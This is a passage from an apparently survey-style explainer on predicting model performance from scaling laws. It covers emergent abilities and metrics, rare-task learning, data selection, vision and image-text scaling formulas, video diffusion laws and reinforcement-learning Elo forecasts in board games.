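Some of the other 61% of tasks may still be predictable. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as irregular if its curve was S-shaped, though the two-step method is designed for such curves. A task can also look irregular because of how researchers tested it. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy changed direction with scale in one study but followed a clean trend in another that used more answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend across models with similar losses but did show one across a wider range of losses. Researchers had to leave out one task because the testing software had an incorrect answer key.

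These examples show that some apparent failures of scaling are failures of measurement, but also that a clean trend in one laboratory may not hold in another. A forecaster needs to check each task with the same prompts, answer options and scoring rules planned for the large model.

### Sudden gains and the choice of metric

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it. Their examples were tasks on which models scored near chance over a wide range of sizes and then improved sharply. By this definition, extrapolating the smaller models' scores could not have predicted the ability.

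Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that sudden jumps in benchmark scores often result from the choice of metric. Over 92% of the emergent abilities they examined on BIG-bench appeared under two metrics, one that gives credit only when the whole answer matches exactly and one that gives credit only when the model ranks the right option first. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, scores improved much more smoothly with model size.

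The effect is easy to reproduce. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, the model must get all of them right, and mistakes at different steps are independent. If the error rate per step halves with each tenfold increase in compute, the chance of a fully correct answer is the per-step success rate raised to the tenth power:

| Compute | Success per step | All ten steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.00001% |
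| 10 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 34.9% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 59.9% |

A forecaster with only the first two runs has scores of 0% and 0.6%. A straight line through them, plotted against the logarithm of compute, predicts less than 2% at compute 1,000, where the true score is 35%. A test of 100 problems may not detect the 0.6%, because the second model has a more than 50% chance of getting every problem wrong. But a forecaster who measured the error rate per step would see it fall from 80% to 40%, and could extend that trend to predict the remaining rows.

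The jump on the all-or-nothing metric still matters even if another metric shows a smooth curve, because a person who needs a working program or a correct sum gets little value from nine right steps out of ten. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a sudden gain in usefulness can come from gradual progress, so a developer who measures the right thing can forecast it. That may be difficult outside made-up examples, because real steps differ in difficulty, mistakes affect later steps, and many answers have no natural division into steps.

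*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) describes another problem with multiple-choice tests. The probability a model gives the right option isn't enough to tell whether the model will choose it, because the choice also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong option 1%, with the rest spread over other possible text, so it answers correctly. If a larger model gives them 4% and 5%, it answers incorrectly, even though the right option has become twice as likely.

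To forecast accuracy, a developer therefore has to predict how probability moves between specific right and wrong answers. Over many questions, some of these movements cancel out, which helps explain why the two-step method works at all. Those that don't cancel leave scatter that limits the accuracy of the method's second curve.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues conclude that carefully chosen metrics reduce irregularities in benchmark scores, such as jumps, but don't eliminate them. They cite *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Du, Zeng and colleagues, which links some gains to a threshold in pretraining loss. If a model has to reach a certain loss before it makes any progress on a task, the scores of models that haven't reached it are of little use for predicting the scores of models that have.

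#### Rare tasks that small models never learn

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason, based on the shape of the scaling law, why a small model might make no progress. A small model's loss can't fall below a limit set by its size, even with unlimited data. If the size and data exponents both equal 0.36, as in the earlier calculation for Chinchilla, a model about seven times larger reaches that limit with a compute-optimal run, and a still larger model trained the same way reaches a lower loss than the small model ever could. This assumes that the power law holds indefinitely, which the researchers acknowledge may not be true.

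They then studied what the small model fails to learn by training a simplified model on 32 tasks at once. The simplified model has room for a limited number of features, the patterns it uses to make predictions. In theory, it keeps the features with the highest utility, which is how often a task appears multiplied by how much the feature helps with that task.

Suppose a common task makes up 10% of the data and a rare one 0.25%, and that in each task the second feature is a quarter as useful as the first, the third a ninth as useful, and so on. Each of the first six features of the common task then has a higher utility than the first feature of the rare one, so a model with little capacity runs out of it before learning any features of the rare task.

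Training adds to small models' disadvantage on rare tasks. Whenever a rare task appears, the model changes slightly to fit it. In a small model, updates from common tasks then overwrite that change before the rare task appears again. A larger model has already learned the common tasks well, so those tasks produce weaker updates and the changes from the rare task can build up.

Huang and colleagues tested this by training language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens. They inserted examples of two invented tasks into the text, one comparing pairs of tokens by a hidden order and the other a form of addition. The examples appeared at rates from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rarer versions, and they could apply the rule to pairs they hadn't seen.

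In another experiment, they kept the total number of examples the same but delivered them in bursts separated by longer gaps. The models learned less with longer gaps, as the explanation predicts. Also as expected, ordinary text often pushed the 20-million-parameter model's parameters along the direction that mattered for the task, drowning out the task's signal, but had almost no effect in that direction in the 1-billion-parameter model.

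This limits Schaeffer and colleagues' remedy, because a soft metric reveals partial progress only if there is some, and in these experiments the small models' loss on the rare tasks stayed high as well. But the study doesn't show that learning is sudden, because it used only five model sizes, with gaps of up to 15-fold between them. It also covers only two artificial tasks and no models above 4 billion parameters.

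The researchers point out that adding more examples of a task may teach it more efficiently than building a larger model. The frequency of a task in the training data therefore matters to a forecast, as well as compute. For example, when the Apple team trained its models on C4, a collection of web pages, instead of a mix that included code and mathematics, the models' scores on those two subjects stayed at chance.

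### Forecasts across model families

The forecasts described so far require the forecaster to train a series of small models. Outsiders usually can't do this, so they fit curves to the scores of published models from many developers. This gives them far more data, but the models differ in training text, design and later tuning as well as in compute.

David Owen's *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024) shows that scores averaged over many tasks are easier to predict than scores on individual tasks. Owen estimated each model's loss from a scaling law and fitted an S-shaped curve from loss to score. For a tenfold increase in compute, the average error was about 6 points for the combined score on BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult tasks, and about 18 points for individual BIG-bench tasks. The individual-task predictions were still better than chance, but an 18-point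 error is too large for a developer who wants to know whether a particular ability will appear.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) put the averaging inside the method. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, they collected benchmark scores for about 100 public models and used principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The forecast then has three links:

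- Within each family, the combined capability measures rise in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of compute.
- Families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, so each has its own line.
- A single S-shaped curve, shared by all families, converts capability into the score on a harder task.

The third link lets a forecaster learn the shape of the curve from other developers' models, much as Meta used Llama 2. Ruan and colleagues found that performance on reasoning and agentic tasks could be predicted this way. They also preregistered predictions for future models, which is rare for benchmark scores. Their method needs benchmark results from the model family being forecast, so it can't predict how efficient an entirely new training recipe will be.

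In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), Zhang, Jin and colleagues forecast the best attainable score instead of the typical one. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that 98% of models fall below after any further tuning by their developers. They used about 5,000 models from a public leaderboard and more than 2,000 others that they tested themselves. At 10²⁴ operations, the estimated limit was 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on the hardest problems in MATH, a competition mathematics test.

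Zhang and colleagues fitted the curve to the models from one period and tested it on those from the next, usually three months later. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. A curve set far too high would also pass this test, because every new model would fall below it and 100% is within 2 points of 98%. They therefore used a second measure, which penalizes curves that are too far from the scores, and it was stable on the same four benchmarks.

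Mathematics was the main exception. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the estimated limit on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in the data. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, it rose from 15% to 52%. Better training methods changed the relation between size and score so much that a mathematics curve fitted to early models was soon useless, even for models no larger than those it was fitted to.

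These tests stayed within the range of compute covered by the earlier models, so they show whether a curve remains valid over time but not whether it holds for a model larger than any before it. Validity over time matters to a company planning a model of a size that has been built before.

### Choosing between datasets

A developer choosing training data needs to know which dataset will give the better large model, but may not need its exact score. In *DataDecide* (2025), Magnusson, Tai and colleagues tested whether small runs can be used to predict the better dataset. They trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on 25 datasets and compared the datasets' ranking at small sizes with their ranking at 1 billion.

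The ranking at 150 million parameters predicted the better of two datasets about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, so about 60 pairs were in the wrong order. Many of these will be pairs of datasets that perform almost equally well, so choosing the worse one makes little difference.

None of the eight methods tested for fitting a scaling law to several model sizes beat ranking at a single size for the same amount of compute. One possible reason is that small errors in the fit can make two curves cross, as happened when Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put the normalization layers, whereas ranking at one size adds no error from extrapolation. Soft metrics helped here too, giving more than 80% correct decisions on several benchmarks, including MMLU and ARC, with only 0.01% of the target model's compute.

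Loss on a general collection of text is a less reliable guide to choosing between training datasets. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama. At the same loss, one dataset appeared to give better scores on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, when they measured loss on C4, but the other did when they measured it on computer code. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that loss corresponds closely to capability when the training data stays fixed, even if the architecture or tokenizer changes, but a comparison of training datasets doesn't meet that condition.

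*DataDecide* tested its predictions only up to 1 billion parameters. A ranking that holds at that size may change at 100 billion, particularly if larger models learn rare tasks that the small ones miss. When Meta chose the data for Llama 3, it used small runs to predict which mix would do best. To check that prediction, it then trained a larger model on the chosen mix and tested it on several benchmarks.

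## Vision models

Developers usually score image models by how often they correctly name the object in a photograph, so forecasts for these models are normally of error rate instead of loss. Error rate has a limit at each end, because an untrained model is occasionally right by chance and even an excellent model gets some photographs "wrong" when they are ambiguous or mislabeled. Scaling curves therefore bend at both ends, and researchers had measured both bends by 2021.

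### Predicting error from model and data size

Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, trained image and language models at many combinations of model size and data. Their largest image experiment used ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. The full-size model was ResNet-50, which has 25.5 million parameters. They also trained narrower versions with as little as 1/4,096 of the parameters, on as little as 1/64 of the photographs.

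Their formula starts from the sum

e = a/n^α + b/m^β + c

where n is the number of training examples and m the number of parameters. The Chinchilla study later used the same form for loss. The sum grows without limit as the model or dataset shrinks, but an error rate can't stay above the level of guessing, ε₀, which is 99.9% for ImageNet. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore converted it with

error = ε₀ · e / √(e² + η²)

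The error is close to ε₀ when e is much larger than the fitted constant η, and about ε₀·e/η when e is much smaller. In the second case, the error follows the two power laws down to a minimum set by c.

"A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales" fitted its formula to models with at most 1/16 of the full parameters and 1/8 of the data, then predicted the error rates of all the larger combinations. The number of passes over the data was constant, so training the full model on the full dataset took about 128 times the compute of the largest run used in the fit. The predictions differed from the measured error rates by 4.5% on average, or about 1.1 percentage points if the true error rate is 25%, with a standard deviation of 4.7%. In a similar test with language models on WikiText-103, the average difference was 0.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.7%.

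Rosenfeld and colleagues used the same hyperparameters at every size, so nobody could tune the large models until they matched the forecast. The method predicted poorly when the small runs did little better than guessing, as on three smaller datasets of textures, aircraft and human actions. Such runs provide almost no information about how fast the error will fall once the model starts to learn.

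### A curve that saturates at both ends

Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, measured the bends on a much larger scale. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. The Google team trained models with 5 million to 2 billion parameters on 1 million to 3 billion images. Training runs took from less than one to more than 10,000 core-days on Google's TPUv3 chips.

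They tested each model on ImageNet in two ways. One was to fine-tune the whole model on the ImageNet training set. The other, called 10-shot, was to freeze the model and fit a simple linear classifier to its output, using only ten labelled photographs per category. The lowest error reached at each level of compute followed

E = a(C + d)^(−b) + c

The constant c is the floor on the predicted error. The constant d produces the bend at the low-compute end by keeping the predicted error finite when compute is zero. Between the bends, the error followed an ordinary power law over more than two orders of magnitude of compute. The formula also worked on ImageNet-21k, a public dataset, with 1 to 13 million images.

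The formula describes only the best use of each compute budget. A model that is too small for its budget stops improving much earlier, as these 10-shot accuracies show:

| Parameters | Images in the training set | After 400,000 steps | After 4 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 million | 30 million | 46.7% | 51.6% |
| 5.5 million | 3 billion | 46.7% | 52.1% |
| 87 million | 30 million | 63.4% | 67.3% |
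| 87 million | 3 billion | 64.3% | 70.6% |
| 303 million | 30 million | 72.2% | 67.2% |
| 303 million | 3 billion | 76.8% | 81.5% |

Giving the smallest model 100 times as many different images improved its accuracy by only half a point, even after the longer training. The model with 303 million parameters gained 14 points from the larger dataset. When it kept training on the smaller dataset, its accuracy fell because it was overfitting, which means learning details of the training images that don't help with new ones. A forecaster who extrapolated from the smallest model's results would have expected almost no benefit from more data.

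The bend at the upper end also makes a plain power law predict too low an error for larger models. The 303-million-parameter model had an error of 23.2% after 400,000 steps on the large dataset. A model with 1 billion parameters and 13 times the compute had an error of 16.7%. A plain power law through these two results predicts an error of 12.9% for the largest model, ViT-G, which used 7.5 times as much compute as the 1-billion-parameter model. ViT-G's actual error was 15.1%.

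The 1.8-billion-parameter ViT-G reached a 10-shot accuracy of 84.86%, more than 5 points above the previous best vision transformer, and a record 90.45% after fine-tuning. However, Zhai and colleagues noticed that their largest models seemed to be starting to do worse than the power law predicted. They fitted their formula to finished runs and did not test it on held-out runs.

The floor may reflect ImageNet more than vision transformers. ViT-G scored 90.81% on a corrected set of ImageNet labels, barely above its predecessor's 90.72%. Zhai and colleagues took this as another sign that the test was nearly saturated.

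They also found that much stronger weight decay on the model's last layer improved few-shot accuracy but made the model worse at its pretraining task. A developer who judged the change by pretraining loss alone would have rejected it.

### Did ViT-22B follow the trend?

ViT-22B, which needed query-key normalization to train stably, extended the series by another factor of 5.5 in parameters. Djolonga and colleagues compared it with smaller models, not with a numerical forecast, so the table takes the trend from two of those models, ViT-g (1.0 billion parameters) and ViT-e (3.9 billion). ObjectNet contains photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. A linear probe, like the 10-shot test, trains a linear classifier on a frozen model, but it uses the full ImageNet training set. In a zero-shot test, the model matches images to written category names without any labelled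 examples.

| Test | ViT-g | ViT-e | ViT-22B | Gain per doubling, g to e | Gain per doubling, e to 22B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, linear probe | 88.51% | 89.26% | 89.51% | 0.38 points | 0.10 points |
| ObjectNet, linear probe | 68.84% | 71.54% | 74.30% | 1.38 points | 1.12 points |
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 85.2% | 85.4% | 85.9% | 0.10 points | 0.20 points |
| ObjectNet, zero-shot | 82.5% | 84.9% | 87.6% | 1.23 points | 1.09 points |

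On the ImageNet linear probe, each doubling in model size produced about a quarter of the earlier gain. Djolonga and colleagues acknowledged these diminishing returns. On ObjectNet, where there was more room for improvement, ViT-22B's gain per doubling nearly matched the earlier rate. The zero-shot gains on ImageNet are too small to establish a trend.

Results on other tests were also mixed. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of objects, the linear-probe score fell from 94.33% to 94.27%. The mean squared error of a linear readout estimating distances in street scenes fell from 0.053 for ViT-e to 0.039 for ViT-22B. At labelling every pixel in an image, ViT-22B scored 2.3 points higher than ViT-G with a sixteenth of the labelled training data, but their scores converged as the amount of data increased.

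Parameter counts also overstate how much larger the ViT-22B run was. ViT-22B had 12 times as many parameters as ViT-G, but it processed only about 11.6 billion images, counting repeats, compared with about 20.5 billion for ViT-G. It therefore used only about 7 times as much compute. A forecast based on model size alone would have predicted too much improvement, and some of the apparent slowdown may come from the shorter training.

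### Choosing a formula by how well it extrapolates

In *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) argued that researchers should judge a scaling law by its error on larger runs rather than its fit to the runs they already have. They trained a vision transformer on up to 500 million examples, counting repeats, and measured its 10-shot error on ImageNet. Power laws with an error floor fitted these results almost equally well with exponents from 0.24 to 0.40. The best fit had an exponent of 0.24, but an exponent of about 0.40 gave the best predictions for 1 to 2 billion examples.

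The difference in exponents matters when deciding whether to collect more data. Ten times as many examples remove 42% of the error above the floor if the exponent is 0.24, and 60% if it is 0.40.

They also proposed a new formula, which they call M4:

(ε − ε∞) / (ε₀ − ε)^α = β·x^c

Here ε is the error rate after x training examples, ε∞ is the floor that the error rate approaches, ε₀ is the error rate of random guessing, and c is negative. When x is small, the right side is large, so ε must be close to ε₀. When x is large, ε approaches the floor, the denominator hardly changes, and the error above the floor falls as a power law. Setting α to zero gives the ordinary power law with a floor.

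To show why this helps, they used an artificial problem in which they flipped 20% of the labels at random, so the lowest achievable error was exactly 20%. The ordinary formula recovered the power law only if they discarded results from small datasets, where the classifier did little better than guessing or had only just begun to improve. M4 recovered it with or without those results.

The main test covered 72 image tasks, which combined six models of three types, four datasets, and 5, 10 or 25 labelled examples per category. For each task, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues fitted the formulas to the first half of the range of training examples and used them to predict the second half. M4 gave the best predictions on more than 70% of the tasks. On language models, it did only about as well as the ordinary formula, probably because their losses already followed a power law throughout the fitted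 range.

An extrapolation factor of at most 2 is very small compared with those of the GPT-4 and Delphi forecasts. The test shows that M4 handles the early bend well, but the formula that predicts best at twice the data could be worse than others at 100 times the data. An independent test of the 0.40 exponent would also need a separate set of larger runs, like the one Lourie and colleagues kept for their final check.

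### Curves with several breaks

M4 can bend at each end, but it can't represent an error that rises for a while and then falls again, or a power law that changes slope partway. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that can do both by joining several power laws smoothly:

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · ∏ᵢ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢfᵢ)

The symbol ∏ multiplies together one factor for each break. Well before a break, x is much smaller than dᵢ, so the factor is close to 1 and has little effect. Well after it, the factor is close to (x/dᵢ)^(−cᵢ), which adds cᵢ to the exponent. The constant fᵢ sets how gradual the change is. If cᵢ is negative enough, the error rises after the break, as in double descent, where a larger model or dataset temporarily makes performance worse.

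Caballero and colleagues tested the formula on the benchmark that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had released. The table shows how often each formula gave the best extrapolation:

| Formula | Image tasks | Language tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 2.78% | 10% |
| Power law with a floor | 4.17% | 5% |
| Power law with an early bend | 9.72% | 10% |
| M4 | 13.89% | 0% |
| Broken power law | 69.44% | 75% |

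The broken power law gave the best predictions on 50 of the 72 image tasks, and M4 on 10. M4 had done best on more than 70% of tasks in its own paper, which compared it with only the first three formulas. In both papers, as with Farseer and Skaling, the newest formula did best.

A share of wins doesn't show the size of the improvement. For 10-shot error on Birds 200, a test of telling bird species apart, the typical errors as a percentage of the true error rate were:

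| Model | Power law with a floor | M4 | Broken power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network, 61M | 6.9% | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| Residual network, 494M | 9.1% | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| Vision transformer, 32M | 4.0% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| Vision transformer, 110M | 6.8% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| MLP mixer, 73M | 9.2% | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| MLP mixer, 226M | 5.5% | 5.2% | 1.9% |

Most of the improvement on these six tasks came from allowing for the early bend. The average error fell from 6.9% to 3.1% with M4, and then to 1.8% with the broken power law.

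#### Breaks beyond the data

No formula can reliably predict a break that has no detectable effect on the runs in the fit. Suppose that, in the broken power law, a break lies at ten times the scale of the largest run and adds 0.3 to the exponent. A gradual break (f = 1) would already lower the error above the floor by 2.8% at the largest run, but a sharp one (f = 0.2) would lower it by less than a millionth. At 100 times the scale of the largest run, either break would cut the error above the floor to about half of what the earlier trend predicts.

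The sharp break therefore can't be detected in advance. Even the gradual break would be hard to detect, because a slightly different exponent could explain most of a 2.8% deviation, and random variation between runs could hide the rest.

Caballero and colleagues accept that their formula can fit any smooth curve if given enough segments, so a good fit proves little, but they reply that it also extrapolates well and often needs only a few breaks to describe the full curve. They report accurate extrapolations to more than ten times the largest scale in the fit. However, most of their plots cover the region around a single break in the fitted curve. The results are therefore good evidence that the formula can continue a bend that has begun to show in the data, but much weaker evidence that it can predict later bends.

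A forecaster can instead widen the error band to allow for a possible break. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that most existing methods produce a single best curve. It uses a prior-data fitted network, a neural network trained on many artificial curves to predict a range of possible continuations for a real curve. If many of the artificial curves have late breaks, the range should be wide. But the researcher has to decide how common such breaks are, and the small runs provide little evidence about that.

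### Image-text models

Many newer vision models learn from images paired with captions. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of an image model and a text model trained together to give similar outputs for a picture and its caption. It can classify a photograph by comparing it with written category names.

*Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) trained open versions of CLIP on up to 2 billion image-text pairs from LAION, a public dataset. Performance followed power laws in zero-shot classification, in finding the right image or caption, and after further training on labelled images. But the open models scaled differently from OpenAI's, despite identical architectures and similar training recipes. The paper concludes that the training data plays a key role in the scaling law.

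A developer therefore can't fit a curve to OpenAI's models and use it to forecast a model trained on LAION. Comparing two datasets at a small scale is also risky when their curves have different slopes. Suppose models trained on one dataset have a 40% error that falls with an exponent of 0.10 as compute grows, and models trained on another have a 44% error that falls with an exponent of 0.16. If neither curve has a floor, the second dataset overtakes the first after less than a fivefold increase in compute.

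Such crossings may not be common, since the text dataset that scored better in small runs in *DataDecide* usually also scored better in larger ones. But a developer choosing between image-text datasets should measure the slope of each dataset's scaling curve as well as its score at one size.

### Video generators

Diffusion models generate images or video by learning to remove noise from corrupted examples. Their validation loss measures how well they remove noise, so it can't be compared with a language model's loss.

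*Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers* (2024) criticizes earlier work for not reporting hyperparameters in enough detail to show whether the models were well tuned. It also argues that a curve fitted only to the best model size for each compute budget is too limited, since a developer may need a smaller model. Its formula predicts loss for any combination of model size and training tokens, assuming the best hyperparameters for each. The paper extends the fitted curves to a model with 1.07 billion parameters and 10 billion training tokens, and to one with 0.72 billion parameters and a compute budget of 5.85 × 10²⁰ operations.

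*How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) fits a law for models that generate driving video:

L(C) = 0.0522 + 0.5955·C^(−0.154)

The researchers tested several combinations of model size and training length at each compute budget and fitted a scaling curve to the best result from each budget. The best model size grew with compute. They used the curve to predict the result of training a model with 9 billion parameters.

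At a loss of 0.07, three-quarters of which is irreducible, a 1% error in the predicted loss would be equivalent to changing compute by a factor of about 1.3. Fitting only the best run at each budget may also make the forecast slightly too optimistic, because some of those runs were probably lucky and a developer usually gets only one attempt at the largest run.

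## Reinforcement learning, from board games to language models

In reinforcement learning, a model (often called an agent) acts, receives rewards and changes its behavior to earn more of them. It has no fixed text or set of photographs to predict, so developers have no single loss to plot against compute. They forecast one of these quantities instead:

- an Elo rating, which measures how well an agent plays against others in a two-player game
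- the return, which is the total reward an agent collects in one attempt at a task, such as its score in a video game
- the pass rate, which is the share of a language model's answers that an automatic checker marks as correct.

The difference between two players' Elo ratings determines their expected scores. Counting a draw as half a win, a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score 64%, and one rated 400 points above should score 91%. A rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of a player's strength, plus a constant. So if every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of Elo points, strength grows as a power law in compute.

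### Hex: forecasting a larger board

In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a board, and each tries to connect their own two sides. A larger board makes the game harder without changing its rules. Jones (2021) used this in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* to test whether results on easy versions of a problem can predict results on harder ones.

Jones trained about 200 agents on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 with AlphaZero, an algorithm developed at DeepMind. An AlphaZero agent uses a neural network to guide a search through possible moves, and learns by playing against itself. Jones set the rating of perfect play to zero and took the best rating that any agent reached at each level of compute. The fitted law is

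Elo = 510·log₁₀(C) − 430·S − 4,400

where C is training compute in operations and S is the number of rows on the board. The rating stops rising at zero, and it can't fall below the level of random play, which the fit puts at 570 − 270·S.

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about 500 points until the agent plays perfectly. Doubling the compute adds about 150, enough to win roughly 70% of games against the agent with half the compute. Each extra row multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by about 7, so perfect play on a 9×9 board needs about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations, compared with 3.4 × 10¹⁴ on a 7×7 board. The bottom of the curve is less certain. According to the paper's text, the gap between random and perfect play grows by 500 points per row, but its fitted constants give 270.

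Jones tested the law by fitting it to only the smaller boards and predicting the results on the larger ones. The errors, which the paper plots but doesn't list, started small and fell roughly exponentially as Jones added more board sizes to the fit. The test is fairly demanding, because predicting perfect play on a 9×9 board from boards of up to 7×7 means extrapolating by a factor of about 50 in compute.

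The forecast also depends on how the agents are rated. Jones first had them all play each other, then checked the results by having each play only against a top agent. The second method was noisier and gave 600 points per tenfold increase in compute. It also implied that each extra row multiplies the compute for perfect play by almost 10 instead of 7. The two versions of the forecast differ by a factor of about 3.6 in predicted compute when extended from 9×9 to 13×13 boards.

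AlphaZero also uses compute while playing, because it searches before every move. Jones found that, on a 9×9 board, an agent trained with ten times as much compute could reach the same rating with about a fifteenth of the search, for example by examining 10 positions per move instead of 150. An Elo forecast therefore applies only to a stated amount of search, which was 64 positions in Jones's main results.

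### Were the champion networks too small?

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and Pentago, two games in which players try to line up their pieces. They varied the width of the networks from 4 to 256 neurons and repeated each training run with six random seeds. They also tested a third game, Oware, in which players capture seeds from pits on a board. These are the fitted exponents:

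| Relation | Connect Four | Pentago | Oware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength against parameters, with ample training | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Strength against compute, at the best network size | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Best network size against compute | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.49 |

An exponent of 0.55 means about 220 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, less than half the gain Jones measured in Hex. Neumann and Gros couldn't explain the difference, but suggested it might come from the games themselves or from Jones having varied the depth of the networks as well as their width.

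The last row of the table follows from the other two if a network at the best size for its compute budget always reaches the same fraction of the strength it would have with unlimited training. In that case N^0.88 must grow in proportion to C^0.55, where N is the number of parameters and C is the compute budget, so the best N grows as C^(0.55/0.88), or about C^0.62. The best sizes measured for Connect Four and Pentago followed this slope closely.

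Neumann and Gros extended the line to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, the DeepMind systems that mastered Go, chess and shogi in 2017. Both networks were far smaller than the optimal size it predicted. If the law applied to them, networks up to 100 times larger would have played better for the same training compute. The published training curves offer some support, because they show both systems training for a long time with little improvement. In the small games, the best use of compute was to stop training well before that point.

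This conclusion is weak as a forecast, because nobody trained the larger networks to check it. Go and chess are much bigger games than those used to fit the exponents, and DeepMind used a different type of network. The exponent is also uncertain. With Oware's exponent of 0.49 instead of 0.62, the champion networks still look too small, but by much less. Neumann and Gros mostly used default hyperparameters and warned that better tuning could change their exponents, as it had for the 2020 language-model laws. Even if larger networks would have been stronger, DeepMind might have preferred small ones because they choose moves faster.

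The study also shows why Elo is a better target than loss for these agents. Neumann and Gros tested the Connect Four agents on positions for which a solver had calculated the right answer. As the networks grew, their error in predicting the winner barely changed, falling slightly and then rising, even though the larger agents won more games.

### Games in which larger agents got worse

In Oware, ratings rose with network size up to a point and then fell. In 2022, Neumann and Gros suspected that the input format caused the drop. Their Oware networks received the number of seeds in each pit, while the networks for the other games received only zeros and ones. Large networks had also failed on a toy problem with non-binary inputs, but they trained normally once each new network had to beat the old one before replacing it.

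They later found the same reversal in Checkers. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) proposes an explanation based on how often each position occurs. In Connect Four and Pentago, frequency follows Zipf's law, so the hundredth most common position appears roughly a hundredth as often as the most common one. The most common positions are openings, since every game starts from the same board and then branches out. Agents learn openings best, although these are the hardest positions to work out by search.

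In Oware and Checkers, the number of possible positions grows at first, then shrinks as players remove pieces. With few arrangements left, many different games end in the same positions. Almost none of the most common Oware positions come from late in the game, but over 80% of those ranked below about 100th in frequency do.

Small networks had little capacity left for these endings. Larger ones learned them better but predicted the outcome of openings worse. The loss matters more than the gain, because a simple search can usually solve an ending. The largest Oware network got better at openings during training, then got worse. Neumann and Gros suggest that the right evaluation of an opening keeps changing as the agent improves, while the result of an ending is already settled, so the network loses only its knowledge of openings.

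The explanation fits the Oware data well but is incomplete. Removing all late positions from the training data didn't fix the problem, and the evidence for Checkers is less clear. Agents trained with different hyperparameters reached higher ratings in Oware, so the reversal is partly due to tuning.

Extrapolating the ratings of smaller agents would have missed the reversal. But the unusual pattern of late positions comes from the rules of the game, so a developer could look for it before training a large agent. Wortsman and colleagues similarly used attention scores to predict a breakdown that didn't show up in the loss of smaller models.

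### Putting return on a smoother scale

Single-player games have no opponents to base an Elo rating on, so researchers usually measure return, the total reward an agent earns. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) explain why return may not follow a smooth curve. In the shooting game StarPilot, an agent earns 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 for finishing the level. It needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20. Return can therefore rise slowly and then quickly even if the agent's ability improves steadily.

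They replaced return with a measure they call intrinsic performance, which is the least compute that any model in the family needs to reach the same return. If the most efficient model that averages 15 points took 10¹⁵ operations to train, every agent that averages 15 has an intrinsic performance of 10¹⁵. With this measure, I, their results followed

I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E)

where N is the number of parameters and E is the number of interactions with the game. The other symbols are positive constants.

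Intrinsic performance is defined so that it rises in proportion to compute for the most efficient models, so this proportionality is not evidence of a scaling law. Hilton and colleagues did find, however, that the formula also describes models that are too large or too small for their training. After they excluded the earliest part of training, it fitted three games from the Procgen benchmark, a one-against-one version of the strategy game Dota 2, and a toy task of labelling handwritten digits.

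The transformation alone can't forecast a score higher than any already reached. A developer can calculate that a run will have ten times the intrinsic performance of any earlier one, but can't convert that into a score, because nobody has yet measured what ten times the compute produces. The formula can still predict how quickly a model of a new size will reach a known score. To forecast a new record, a developer needs a metric that already follows a simple trend, which Hilton and colleagues call a natural performance metric.

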